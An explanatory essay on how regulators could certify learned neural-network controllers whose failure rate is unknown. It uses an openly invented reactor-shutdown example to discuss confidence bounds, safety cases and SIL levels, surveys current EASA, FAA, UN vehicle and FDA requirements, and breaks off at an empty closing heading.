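# Certifying learned controllers for safety-critical use when their error rate is unknown

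## Control policies, error rates and certificates

In safety certification, an authority (for example, an aviation or nuclear regulator) examines the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use and decides whether to accept it. These systems include controllers, which read measurements and act on them. Many safety controllers follow a rule with a single number in it, such as the pressure at which to vent a tank, the temperature at which to shut down a reactor, or how many seconds before a possible collision to warn a pilot. An inspector can read this number, ask where it came from, and check that the equipment acts on it.

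Machine learning offers another way to build a controller. Engineers run a training program on data or in simulation to produce a rule that can use several measurements at once. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the newer aircraft collision-avoidance standard, ACAS X, uses weighted risk models developed through machine learning, whereas its predecessor, TCAS, used an algorithm that engineers designed scenario by scenario. The FAA also acknowledges that the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI. Conventional assurance assumes that a designer can explain every aspect of the design, which is hard to do for a learned rule. Whoever certifies a learned controller must therefore rely much more on evidence of how it behaves, and at the outset nobody knows how often it errs.

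### Fixed and learned policies

A control policy is a rule that maps what a controller measures to what it does. The simplest is a fixed threshold rule, which acts when one measured quantity passes a preset value. An adaptive controller here means one whose action depends on several live measurements. An engineer can write such a policy by hand, as a formula or a table. A learned policy comes from training instead, and is usually a neural network, a long formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that the training program sets.

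In supervised learning, the program adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs match examples with known correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions in an environment, normally a simulated one, and adjusts the numbers according to a reward. Regulators addressed supervised learning first. The March 2024 guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, concentrated on it. A new version, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds reinforcement learning.

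Whether training stops before release matters a great deal to a certifier. EASA calls it offline learning when developers freeze the model at the end of development, and online learning when the model's parameters keep changing with data from operation. The FAA calls the first "learned" and the second "learning" AI (it avoids "offline" and "online" because readers might think of an internet connection). In a roadmap passage reproduced by Urban Air Mobility News, the FAA says that a learned system stays under the designer's control, so the designer can carry out the safety assurance during design and validation. The FAA also warns in the roadmap, as reported in Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, that a learning system may adapt in ways that degrade its performance and weaken its original safety profile.

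EASA lists "adaptive learning" as another name for online learning, but an adaptive controller need not learn in service. It can respond to new measurements every second through a fixed formula. Developers can still improve a controller whose model is frozen. The NASA memorandum *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) describes how they can collect data in service, retrain offline, and replace one frozen model with another. The replacement is a new policy, and evidence about the old one does not automatically apply to it.

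### An invented reactor

The plant in this example and its figures are invented. A chemical company makes its product in batches, in a vessel where the reaction gives off heat and cooling water carries it away. If the cooling falls short, the batch warms and the reaction speeds up, giving off still more heat. Above 115 °C, nothing can stop the reaction. A shutdown system can end it by flooding the vessel with an inhibitor, but the inhibitor takes five minutes to work, and the temperature keeps rising during that time.

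For years the plant has used a fixed rule of shutting down at 90 °C. The company now proposes a learned policy that would decide when to shut down based on the temperature, its rate of rise and the coolant flow. Engineers trained the policy in simulation and then froze it.

A demand is a situation in which harm follows unless the controller acts correctly. Here it is a batch that would pass 115 °C without a shutdown. The company wants certification that the learned policy misses at most 1 shutdown in 10,000 demands. This rate is per demand, not per year. If a vessel meets five demands a year, a policy exactly at the limit would miss one shutdown every 2,000 years on average, or one every 20 years across a hundred such vessels.

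### Missed and false actions

The controller can fail in two ways. In a missed action, it responds to a demand by shutting down too late or not at all. In a false action, it shuts down a batch that would have stayed below 115 °C without intervention. A false shutdown spoils the batch and wears out equipment. It may also do harm more slowly, because operators who have seen many needless shutdowns have a reason to look for a way to bypass the system.

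Reducing one error often increases the other, as the 90 °C rule shows. Suppose a batch warms steadily at *r* degrees per minute. It keeps warming for five minutes after the rule triggers, so it peaks at 90 + 5*r*, and the shutdown comes in time only if *r* is below 5. To catch faster batches, the company could lower the threshold to 80 °C, which would cover every rise below 7 degrees per minute. But some harmless batches warm to 84 °C and then settle, and the lower threshold would end those too. Better information can sometimes reduce both errors at once, which is the main attraction of a learned policy. Once engineers have built the policy, though, any adjustment that makes it quicker to shut down brings back the same trade-off.

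The two errors also need separate counts. If one batch in 1,000 is a demand, a controller that never shuts anything down is right about 99.9% of batches but misses every demand. A certifier may therefore learn almost nothing about missed shutdowns from a developer's accuracy figure, however good it is. Agogino and colleagues note that the usual performance measures in supervised learning quantify the average error over a data set and do not readily relate to safety objectives.

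### What is unknown about the failure rate

The claim about the reactor concerns the true failure rate *p*, the long-run frequency of dangerous failures per demand. Nobody can observe *p*. A test team can estimate it by running the controller through *n* demands, counting *k* misses and computing *k*/*n*, but the estimate would vary if the team repeated the tests with fresh demands. For example, a policy whose true rate is exactly the limit of 1 in 10,000 would show no misses in about 37% of test campaigns of 10,000 demands, giving an estimate of zero.

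For this reason certifiers also ask for an upper confidence bound, computed from the tests by a method whose result falls below the true error rate in at most a stated share of repeated test campaigns, often 5%. With no misses in 10,000 demands, the 95% bound is about 3 in 10,000, so these tests do not yet establish the company's claim. The 5% is not the probability that this particular policy's error rate exceeds its bound. Calculating that probability would also require an assumption, made before the tests, about how likely different error rates are.

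A frozen policy can have an error rate even though it is a fixed program that produces the same output from the same readings. It may always fail in certain circumstances, but nobody can predict when those circumstances will arise. Engineers have long divided failures into random ones, such as a worn-out valve, and systematic ones, which come from a design fault and recur whenever the same circumstances do. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls this division "very misleading" and argues that a probabilistic approach to software is inevitable.

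A formula separates the parts of the uncertainty:

$$p = \sum_s q(s)\,m(s)$$

Here *s* is one kind of demand, such as a certain course of temperature and coolant flow. *q*(*s*) is the share of demands in service that are of this kind, and *m*(*s*) is 1 if the policy misses it and 0 if it catches it. (With noisy sensors *m*(*s*) can lie in between.) The company does not know *q* exactly, because it depends on future pump failures, impurities and weather. Although *m* is fixed, nobody has worked it out for most situations. If each of the three instruments can show 1,000 values, there are a billion combinations at a single instant. A test of 10,000 demands with 100 readings each covers at most a million of them. Many of the rest will never occur in the plant, but no one has a list of which ones. Agogino and colleagues draw the same conclusion about learned models in general. They say that performance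 on unseen inputs "can only be empirically determined" because complete sampling of the inputs is infeasible.

The formula also shows that the failure rate depends on both the policy and its surroundings. Suppose the policy misses every batch in which the coolant pump fails at full load, and catches everything else. In the company's plant, such batches make up 1 in 20,000 demands, so the policy fails half as often as the claim allows. In a sister plant with older pumps, they make up 1 in 2,000, so the same policy fails five times as often as the claim allows. A difference like this between the situations tested and those met in service is called a distribution shift.

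Statisticians often picture a policy in service as a series of draws from an urn. Each ball is a demand, and the red balls are the demands the policy would miss. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* traces the idea through more than forty years of software engineering and reports that it has worked well for assessing protection software for British nuclear plants. The model applies only if the chance of success is the same at every draw. A distribution shift breaks that condition by changing the mix of balls. Online learning also breaks it by changing which balls are red between draws, so past draws no longer describe the current urn.

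### What a certificate states

A certificate, in the regulatory sense, is a reasoned claim, accepted by an authority, about a stated system in a stated operating domain. The reasoning usually takes the form of a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Test reports alone are not enough, because the argument must explain how the evidence supports the overall claim, as Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues stress. They also recommend a separate argument about how much confidence the safety argument deserves. For the reactor, the safety argument might rest on a long run of test demands without a miss. The confidence argument would then have to justify treating the test demands as a fair sample of real ones.

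The operating domain is the set of conditions for which the certificate holds. EASA's definition includes the permitted ranges of the operating parameters, their distribution, and the dependencies between them, so the permitted range of one parameter may vary with the value of another. For the reactor, the minimum coolant flow could depend on the size of the batch. The distribution is needed because *q* appears in the formula for the failure rate, and two plants that stay within the same limits can differ in how often they approach them.

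Mathematicians use the word "certificate" differently, and the literature on learned controllers uses both senses. A barrier certificate is a function of the system's state that is at or below zero at every permitted starting point and above zero in every unsafe state, and that the system's motion can never take from zero or below to above zero. If such a function exists, the system never reaches an unsafe state. An applicant might submit the function as one piece of evidence, but its existence does not mean that an authority has accepted anything. The guarantee also depends on the function's assumptions. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, point out that new obstacles or changed constraints after deployment can create unsafe regions that the original function did not exclude. In the reactor,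 a new recipe that runs away at 110 °C would create such a region.

### Kinds of evidence

Testing runs the real controller on a sample of demands and counts the misses. It needs no theory of how the network works, and it catches faults in wiring and code as well as in the policy. Its weakness is that the result depends on the sample. The test data should be independent of the training data, since a network can do well on examples it was fitted to and badly on others. They should also resemble the demands the controller will meet in service, but Agogino and colleagues acknowledge that test data only stand in for the true distribution of inputs, which is unknown. Dangerous demands are also expensive to stage, and the company could not realistically provoke 10,000 runaway reactions in a real vessel.

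A computer model of the vessel lets engineers run far more demands than they could on the real plant and seek out the rare ones. They can also study the closed loop, meaning the controller and the thing it controls together, in which each action changes what the controller measures next. However, the results apply only to the model. If the model assumes the inhibitor works in four minutes when it really needs five, even a million clean runs would not reveal the error. Engineers need measurements from the plant to show that the model matches it.

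A proof establishes *m*(*s*) for a whole region of situations at once, without sampling. It suits the historical view of safety in control engineering, which *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI (2025)* describes as the requirement that a system starting within a safe set remain there. The same report lists neural network policies among the components that are difficult to verify formally. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis (2026)* explains part of the difficulty. Exact methods search for a counterexample and show that none exists, but they are hard to scale to deep networks and systems with many variables. Bound propagation needs less computation. It takes a range of inputs and computes a range certain to contain every output of the network. The computed range is generally wider than the true one, so the method can fail to prove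 that a safe policy is safe. A proof, like a simulation, also applies only to a mathematical description of the plant.

Proof and simulation can both produce a reassuring number, so an applicant should state which method produced each one. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers (2026)* calls for a certified bound or, where no certificate exists, "a clearly labeled simulation estimate". It also treats the output of training as a candidate and relies on a later test, independent of the training method, for the guarantee.

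Service records are the best source for *q* because they come from real demands in real conditions, without modelling. Agogino and colleagues suggest using operational data to confirm that performance in use matches performance on the test set. But service records accumulate slowly, and only after release. When the company applies for its certificate, the learned policy has no service record, and every log in the control room comes from the years under the 90 °C rule.

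## Stating the claim and finding out what the authority requires

The company wants to certify that its learned policy misses at most 1 shutdown in 10,000 demands. Two honest engineers could score the same test differently under this wording. Suppose the policy orders a shutdown in time, but the inhibitor valve sticks and the batch runs away. One engineer blames the valve and records a success, while the other records a miss. The certifier and the company need to agree on how to score such cases before testing starts, because afterwards each side will know which answer suits it.

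### A claim that tests can refute

A testable claim states the failure event, the unit of counting, the operating domain, the target and the confidence. The company could write:

> Version 3 of the policy orders a shutdown too late, or never, on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. A demand is a batch that would pass 115 °C without a shutdown, and an order is too late if it comes less than five minutes before that point. The claim covers recipes A to D in batches of 2 to 4 tonnes, with coolant entering at 5 to 25 °C and all three instruments in calibration. In tests on independently drawn demands, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate must be at or below 1 in 10,000.

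This wording counts a stuck valve as the valve's failure, not the policy's. That is a fair way to judge the policy, but the people who work near the vessel depend on the whole shutdown system. If the valve sticks on 1 demand in 2,000, the system fails on about 6 demands in 10,000, five of them because of the valve. Even if the policy failed a tenth as often, the total would only fall to 5.1 in 10,000. So the certifier also needs a figure for the complete system, and a record of how much of that figure the company has allotted to the policy.

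Whether a demand occurred depends on what the batch would have done without a shutdown. In a simulation, engineers can find out by running the same batch with and without the shutdown. In the plant, once the policy has flooded a vessel, nobody can tell whether the batch would have settled at 112 °C. Operators can count runaways, but they cannot reliably tell which shutdowns were needed. If the authority plans to check the claim in service, the claim may have to use a unit that operators can count, such as runaways per vessel-year.

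The claim also needs a limit on false actions, for instance that the policy shuts down at most 1 in 500 of the batches that would have stayed below 115 °C. Without it, a policy that shut down every batch would pass.

The confidence level is easy to leave out, but the parties should agree on it at the start because it affects how many tests the company must run. To show the target at 95% confidence, the company needs about 30,000 test demands without a miss, and at 99% it needs about 46,000. The parties should also fix the number of tests in advance. If the team can stop testing whenever the bound meets the target, it will pass bad policies more often than the stated 5%.

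### From demands to hours, miles and injuries

A failure rate per demand does not give the expected harm until someone multiplies it by the number of demands:

$$H = N \times d \times p \times h$$

Here *H* is the expected number of injuries a year, *N* the number of vessels, *d* the demands per vessel per year, *p* the failure rate per demand and *h* the average number of people hurt in a runaway. With 100 vessels, five demands a year each, a policy whose failure rate is exactly at the limit and two people hurt in each runaway, *H* is 0.1, or one injury every ten years.

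Suppose the company trusts its new controller enough to run hotter recipes, and demands rise from five a year to twenty. Expected injuries quadruple even though the policy still misses 1 in 10,000 demands. A certificate that limits only *p* allows this, so a careful certifier also writes down the demand rate *d* that the safety argument assumes.

At the limit, the average is one runaway in 2,000 vessel-years, which is 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour counting all 8,760 hours in a year. If the vessel runs for only 6,000 hours a year, the rate is 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per operating hour. Both rates are correct, so whoever writes the claim has to specify calendar hours or operating hours.

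For vehicles, the choice between measuring failures per hour and per mile can favour one design over another. The United States has a little more than one road death per 100 million vehicle miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 100 million miles take 3.3 million hours, so the rate is roughly 3 deaths per 10 million hours. A cautious automated car that averaged 15 miles an hour, with the same number of crashes per mile, would have half as many per hour, but its passengers would be no safer on any given journey.

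### Absolute targets

An absolute target sets a rate without reference to any other system. The best known is in aviation, where FAA and EASA guidance for large aeroplanes says that each catastrophic failure condition should be "extremely improbable", meaning that it occurs no more than about once in a billion flight hours on average (10⁻⁹ per hour). A catastrophic failure condition is one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most people on board.

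The guidance also gives the derivation, which is rougher than the figure suggests. Historically there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The regulators did not want new aircraft to do worse. They assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, and they divided the allowance equally among them. The resulting limit of one per billion flight hours applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. A design with 300 such conditions could meet the limit on every one and still have three times the intended accident rate. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year, with 100 conditions per aircraft all exactly at the limit, would average five such accidents a year.

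IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, uses bands. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand, if demands come at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands come more often or control is continuous |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
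| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns match closely for a system that meets one demand a year, because a year has nearly 10,000 hours. At other demand rates, they can give different levels. For example, a policy that misses 1 in 2,000 demands is SIL 3 in the per-demand column. On a vessel with 50 demands a year, however, that policy would allow about 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ runaways an hour, which is SIL 1 in the hourly column. The company's vessels meet five demands a year, so they belong in the hourly column, where their 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ an hour falls within SIL 3.

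Engineers calculate a failure rate for hardware that wears out at random and compare it with the SIL band, but for software IEC 61508 instead has tables of development techniques, with stronger recommendations at higher levels. "SIL 3 software" therefore describes how people built the program, and quite possibly nobody has measured how often it fails. Aviation has the same gap. Its software standard, DO-178C, defines five levels, from A (for software whose failure could be catastrophic) to E (no safety effect), and warns that developing software to a level does not give it a failure rate.

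Nor do the old tables of techniques fit a network whose behaviour comes from data. The standards bodies are working on an AI counterpart, ISO 22440, but slides in ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026) still listed it as a draft in June 2026. (ELISA is a Linux Foundation project on safety-critical uses of Linux.)

### Relative targets

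A relative target compares the new system with something already in use. French railways, for example, have long required a new system to be, overall, at least as good as the one it replaces. A relative target is useful in practice because the company may be able to show that the learned policy misses fewer shutdowns than the 90 °C rule before anyone can determine either rate.

But passing the comparison may mean little if the old system was poor. If the 90 °C rule misses 1 demand in 200, a learned policy that misses 1 in 250 would count as "no worse" but would still miss forty times as many demands as the company's absolute target allows.

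A total can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose two plants each face 1,000 demands, and the old rule misses 5 at each plant. The new policy misses 1 at the first plant and 8 at the second. The total falls from 10 to 9, but the second plant's workers are worse off, and they have reason to object if the certificate mentions only the total.

A standard based on comparison can also weaken over time if each new product becomes the baseline for the next. In the United States, manufacturers bring most moderate-risk medical devices to market by showing "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale. If reviewers let each of five generations be 10% worse than the one before, the fifth would be 61% worse than the original. The law sets no such allowance, but trials of ordinary size may be unable to detect small differences.

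If the baseline is human performance, the certifier must also decide which humans to include. Crash statistics include drivers who were drunk, asleep or on the phone. Nobody keeps separate statistics for competent drivers, so there is no figure for a target such as "as good as a competent driver" unless someone constructs one. In practice, assessors apply this target case by case, asking whether a competent driver would have avoided the particular crash.

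### What aviation authorities ask

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal would give aviation its own detailed specifications for meeting the requirements of the EU's AI Act. AVweb reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

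The proposal covers what EASA calls Level 1 systems, which assist a person who makes the decisions, and Level 2 systems, which can act automatically while a person oversees them. It excludes Level 3 systems, where a person steps in only on an alert or not at all. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* adds that EASA has postponed reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and generative AI. In comments printed in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it deliberately limits how critical a function AI may perform at first and does not permit learning during operation in certified environments.

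An aircraft equivalent of the reactor policy would probably be out of scope for several reasons. It acts without waiting for a person, a missed action could kill someone, and its engineers may well have used reinforcement learning. The applicant would have to negotiate with the authority. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes how EASA already handles early applicants through special conditions written for each project. Even through this route, EASA initially refuses machine learning in items at the two highest assurance levels, A and B.

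Proposed Issue 3 of EASA's concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, has a wider scope, covering reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3. EASA took comments until 12 August. The paper is non-binding guidance, but it shows applicants what kind of evidence EASA expects to ask for.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog, reports that EASA's text could let an applicant who shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall reduce the required assurance by one level, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. If this account is right, the rule would mix relative and absolute targets, because a comparison with present practice could reduce the assurance work that the severity of a failure would otherwise require. An applicant should check EASA's own text before counting on this.

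EASA mainly asks for a process, and the applicant proposes the numbers used in it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds" in one of its objectives. These bounds limit how much worse a model may do on new inputs than on the data its developers used. EASA does not say how small the bounds must be. Applicants choose suitable measures, justify the values and test against them on independent data.

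The industry standard meant to fill in the details is late. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, are jointly drafting it as ED-324/ARP6983. Their August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The page also lists a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, scheduled for 30 June 2027.

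The first issue will cover only supervised learning that stops before release, and only up to assurance level C, which applies to failures that reduce safety margins or cause some injuries. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that there is no agreement yet on guidance for levels A and B.

The slides contain two statements that are hard to reconcile. The first is that a deployed model is ordinary software, "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. The second is that safety in machine learning depends on performance at thresholds and on accepting some error. A network that misreads 2% of its test images is incorrect by any normal software standard, but it may still be good enough for its job. Anyone who certifies against the finished standard will have to ask where the threshold came from.

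Bezzecchi and colleagues say the FAA worries about the draft's emphasis on how people develop a model, and would rather evaluate the deployed model. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described measurable properties, including expected error, statistical confidence and sensitivity to small changes in the input. It expects applicants to turn these into requirements and then show that the deployed system meets them.

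A technical reason supports the FAA's position. Testers of conventional software check that their tests have exercised every part of the code. In a neural network, nearly every part contributes to every calculation, so a single test can score 100% on this check, as the same paper points out, and a certifier learns nothing about the errors from that score.

The FAA's experience so far is with a function much easier to certify than a shutdown system. Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, and agreed with the FAA on how to show compliance. The function is rated level D, the second lowest, and the pilot can ignore the advice.

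### What the UN driving regulation asks

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. According to an AFP report in The Korea Herald, countries voted on the same requirements under two agreements. Parties to the first, from 1958, will accept one another's approvals, so a manufacturer approved in one country can sell in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under the second, from 1998, which doesn't provide for mutual recognition. UN News (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but a UN official told AFP that they would take effect in January 2027. The later date fits the six months' notice that the 1958 agreement requires.

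A manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning the organisation and procedures it uses to find and control risks from design until the vehicles are retired. Auditors must examine this system. The manufacturer must also test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and write a safety case for the whole driving task, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). After launch, it must monitor its vehicles and report on them.

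Most of the evidence for rare situations will come from simulation, so the rules on test tools matter to a certifier. Manufacturers have to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet credibility criteria. UN experts have drafted guidance on how to do this, which GlobalAutoRegs describes as explaining the requirements without adding any.

The draft global regulation requires an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This target is relative and does not specify a crash rate. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict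 pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report at GlobalAutoRegs. The law firm Sidley interprets the draft the same way in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The regulation therefore requires an argument backed by an audited process. This approach suits a machine that meets too many kinds of situation for any fixed set of tests to cover. But an authority has to judge the argument, and under the 1958 agreement one country's authority decides for all. Two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is unreasonable, with no figure to settle the matter. Manufacturers would then have a reason to apply to the one that is easier to persuade. China's representative told a January session, whose report GlobalAutoRegs also carries, that the country's national rules add more detailed provisions to the UN text.

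Work on a second phase has begun. On 2 October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments that include an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The plan is a response to the fact that thousands of cars may run the same frozen policy, so a kind of situation that makes one fail will make them all fail, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects only one car.

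The federal regulator requires less of American manufacturers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a public docket on 31 July 2026 about updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on the safety case. The comment period runs for a year.

### What the FDA asks

In an automated insulin dosing system, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, a program calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can kill within hours. In 2018 and 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created separate device classes for the sensor, the pump and the program, each with its own "special controls", legal requirements that every device in the class must meet.

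The FDA sets numerical accuracy requirements for the sensor, with confidence levels. For sensor readings below 70 milligrams per decilitre, the manufacturer must measure the share that fall within 15 milligrams per decilitre of a blood test, and the lower 95% confidence bound on that share must exceed 85%. With 1,000 independent readings, about 870 would have to fall within the margin. The limits differ for other ranges.

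The regulation allows no cases of the most dangerous sensor error in the manufacturer's study. This error is a reading above 180 when the blood test shows less than 70, which may lead the program to give insulin to somebody who already has too much. How strict this rule is compared with a percentage limit depends on the size of the study. Finding no cases in 300 readings would be compatible with a true rate of 1 in 100, while finding none in 30,000 would be compatible with a rate of 1 in 10,000.

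The numerical requirements do not cover the program that chooses the dose, so the regulation sets no maximum rate of dangerous doses. The manufacturer must supply clinical data that show "appropriate" performance in the people who will use the device, and the FDA decides what is appropriate. The FDA also requires studies of how people use and misuse the device, and a plan for secure and reliable communication between the parts.

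The FDA permits more change in service than EASA does. In 2023 it cleared the iLet, a system whose dosing program keeps adjusting itself to the wearer. Engineers designed the method of adjustment in advance, so this is not a network retraining itself without limits, but the program's parameters do change while a patient depends on it.

For larger changes, manufacturers can use a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, gives the procedure for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The procedure covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the criteria an update must meet before release. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it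 without a new application for each.

Such a plan turns the certificate into approval of a procedure for producing future policies, with numbers that the manufacturer proposed and the FDA reviewed. The certificate's value then depends on the acceptance test. If the company had such a plan for the reactor and used the same 30,000 simulated demands every year, its engineers would gradually fit the policy to those demands, and the test would no longer measure how well the policy handles new ones. The law guards against the drift described earlier, because a competitor can claim equivalence only to the version the FDA originally cleared, not to later ones released under the plan.

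### Whether to set a number for software

None of these authorities sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures for the learned part itself, partly because nobody can show a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing. An applicant who had to claim such a rate would fill the gap in the evidence with assumptions and then report a figure more precise than the evidence justifies.

There are other good arguments against stating the claim as a failure rate. The rate applies to a policy in a particular place, and the same policy can fail ten times as often elsewhere, as in the sister plant with older pumps. Engineers cannot learn what to repair by counting failures, but they might by reviewing the training data. Developers who know the test can also retrain a learned policy to pass it without making it any safer in the plant.

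On the other hand, engineers need a failure rate for the policy to calculate the risk of the whole shutdown system. The reactor's valve sticks on 5 demands in 10,000, and an engineer cannot add "developed under an audited process" to that. Without a rate, the calculation either leaves the policy out, which amounts to assuming that it never fails, or includes somebody's guess. A numerical claim can also be checked against what happens in use. If the company claims 1 miss in 10,000 and three vessels run away in the first year, the claim is clearly in doubt. After the same year, the company could still defend a claim of "no unreasonable risk" by adding a paragraph to the safety case.

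An authority that refuses to name an acceptable error rate still accepts one whenever it certifies a controller, but does so without telling the people at risk.

The FDA's treatment of the glucose sensor suggests that the authority can set a numerical requirement and a confidence level when the event is common enough to count in an affordable study. If the event is too rare for that, the authority has to rely more on process and argument, and should say so in the certificate.

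The reactor lies between the two. A hundred vessels together meet 500 demands a year, so the company would wait sixty years for 30,000. It could simulate that many in a short time, but the result would be only as good as the model of the vessel. The certifier can reasonably insist on the number for this policy, and should then expect much of the safety case to be about the simulator.

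## When live information beats a fixed threshold

A certifier who knew the failure rate could tell whether the learned policy meets its target, but not whether it would make the plant safer. The plant already has a working rule, and replacing it makes sense only if the extra readings (coolant flow and rate of rise) improve decisions more than the policy's own mistakes worsen them.

### Why engineers choose fixed thresholds

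A technician can check the 90 °C rule in an afternoon by warming the sensor and watching when the inhibitor valve opens. The people around the vessel can also predict what the rule will do. An operator who sees 86 °C knows that four degrees are left and can start a second cooling pump. The operator can't plan like that under a policy that might shut the vessel down at 81 °C or at 94 °C.

A fixed limit is also hard to weaken gradually. A manager who wants to run hotter batches has to get somebody to change the limit of 90, and the change leaves a record. When the rule weighs circumstances, people can find a reasonable-sounding excuse for each delay, and a series of small retunings can loosen the rule without anyone having decided to loosen it.

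The rule also needs only one instrument. If each instrument reads wrongly on 1 day in 1,000, a controller that depends on three of them gets at least one wrong reading on about 3 days in 1,000.

The drawback is that one value has to serve situations that differ, which is why lowering the 90 °C limit to catch faster batches would also end harmless ones. (A cockpit warning given at a fixed time to collision has the same defect.)

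### What extra information is worth

Decision theory puts a value on a measurement. Let *L*(*a*, *s*) be the loss from taking action *a* in situation *s*. Without a measurement, the best the controller can do is to take the single action with the lowest average loss. With a reading *x*, it can take the action with the lowest average loss among the situations that produce that reading. The value of the reading is the difference:

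$$V = \min_a \mathbb{E}\big[L(a,s)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}\big[L(a,s)\mid x\big]\Big]$$

*V* is never negative, because a controller can always act as it would have without the reading. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), assuming that obtaining the evidence takes no resources.

Suppose 85 °C is the last chance to act, any shutdown counts as a loss of 1, and a runaway counts as a loss of 1,000. Of the batches that reach 85 °C, 1 in 2,000 would run away if allowed to continue. The average loss per batch is 0.5 if they all continue and 1 if they are all shut down, so the better fixed choice is to continue. Now suppose a coolant reading is also available. Flow is low in a tenth of these batches, and 1 in 250 of those would run away. Shutting down only the low-flow batches contributes 0.1 to the average loss, and runaways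 among the rest contribute another 0.1, so using the reading cuts the average loss from 0.5 to 0.2.

### When the probabilities are estimates

That calculation used the true probabilities, which the company doesn't have. Suppose its engineers have records of 1,100 batches that reached 85 °C, and the only runaway among them happened at normal flow. Such a record is plausible, since a fifth of all runaways in the example happen at normal flow.

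The records suggest a risk of 1 in 990 at normal flow and none at low flow. An engineer who trusted them would shut down every normal-flow batch and let the low-flow ones continue. The true average loss would be 1.3 per batch, compared with 0.5 if the engineer ignored the flow meter. Without the flow reading, the same records would have led the engineer to the right fixed choice.

The gain from live information is *V* − *R*, where *R* is the loss from acting on wrong estimates. Here *V* is 0.3 and *R* is 1.1, so the gain is −0.8. More readings can raise *V*, but they also tend to raise *R* because there is more to estimate from the same records.

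Overfitting means treating a coincidence in the data as a real pattern. A network is more prone to it than a rule with one adjustable number, because a network has thousands of numbers to adjust.

Psychologists and economists have measured how much overfitting can reduce accuracy. In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein used 20 data sets to predict which of two things, such as two cities, would score higher on some measure. On the data used for fitting, multiple regression, which weighs all the available cues, was right 77% of the time, and a simple rule based only on the best cue that distinguished the two was right 75% of the time. On new data, the simple rule did better, at 71% compared with 68% for regression.

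Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal found something similar for investments in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009). They tested 14 methods of choosing a portfolio from past returns, and none consistently beat splitting the money equally. They calculated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat an equal split among 25 assets.

These studies show what happens when data are scarce compared with the number of things to estimate, not that simple rules are better in general. The company trained its policy in simulation, where engineers can run as many batches as they like, so sampling error matters much less, though its estimates can still be wrong if the simulator is inaccurate.

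### The break-even error rate

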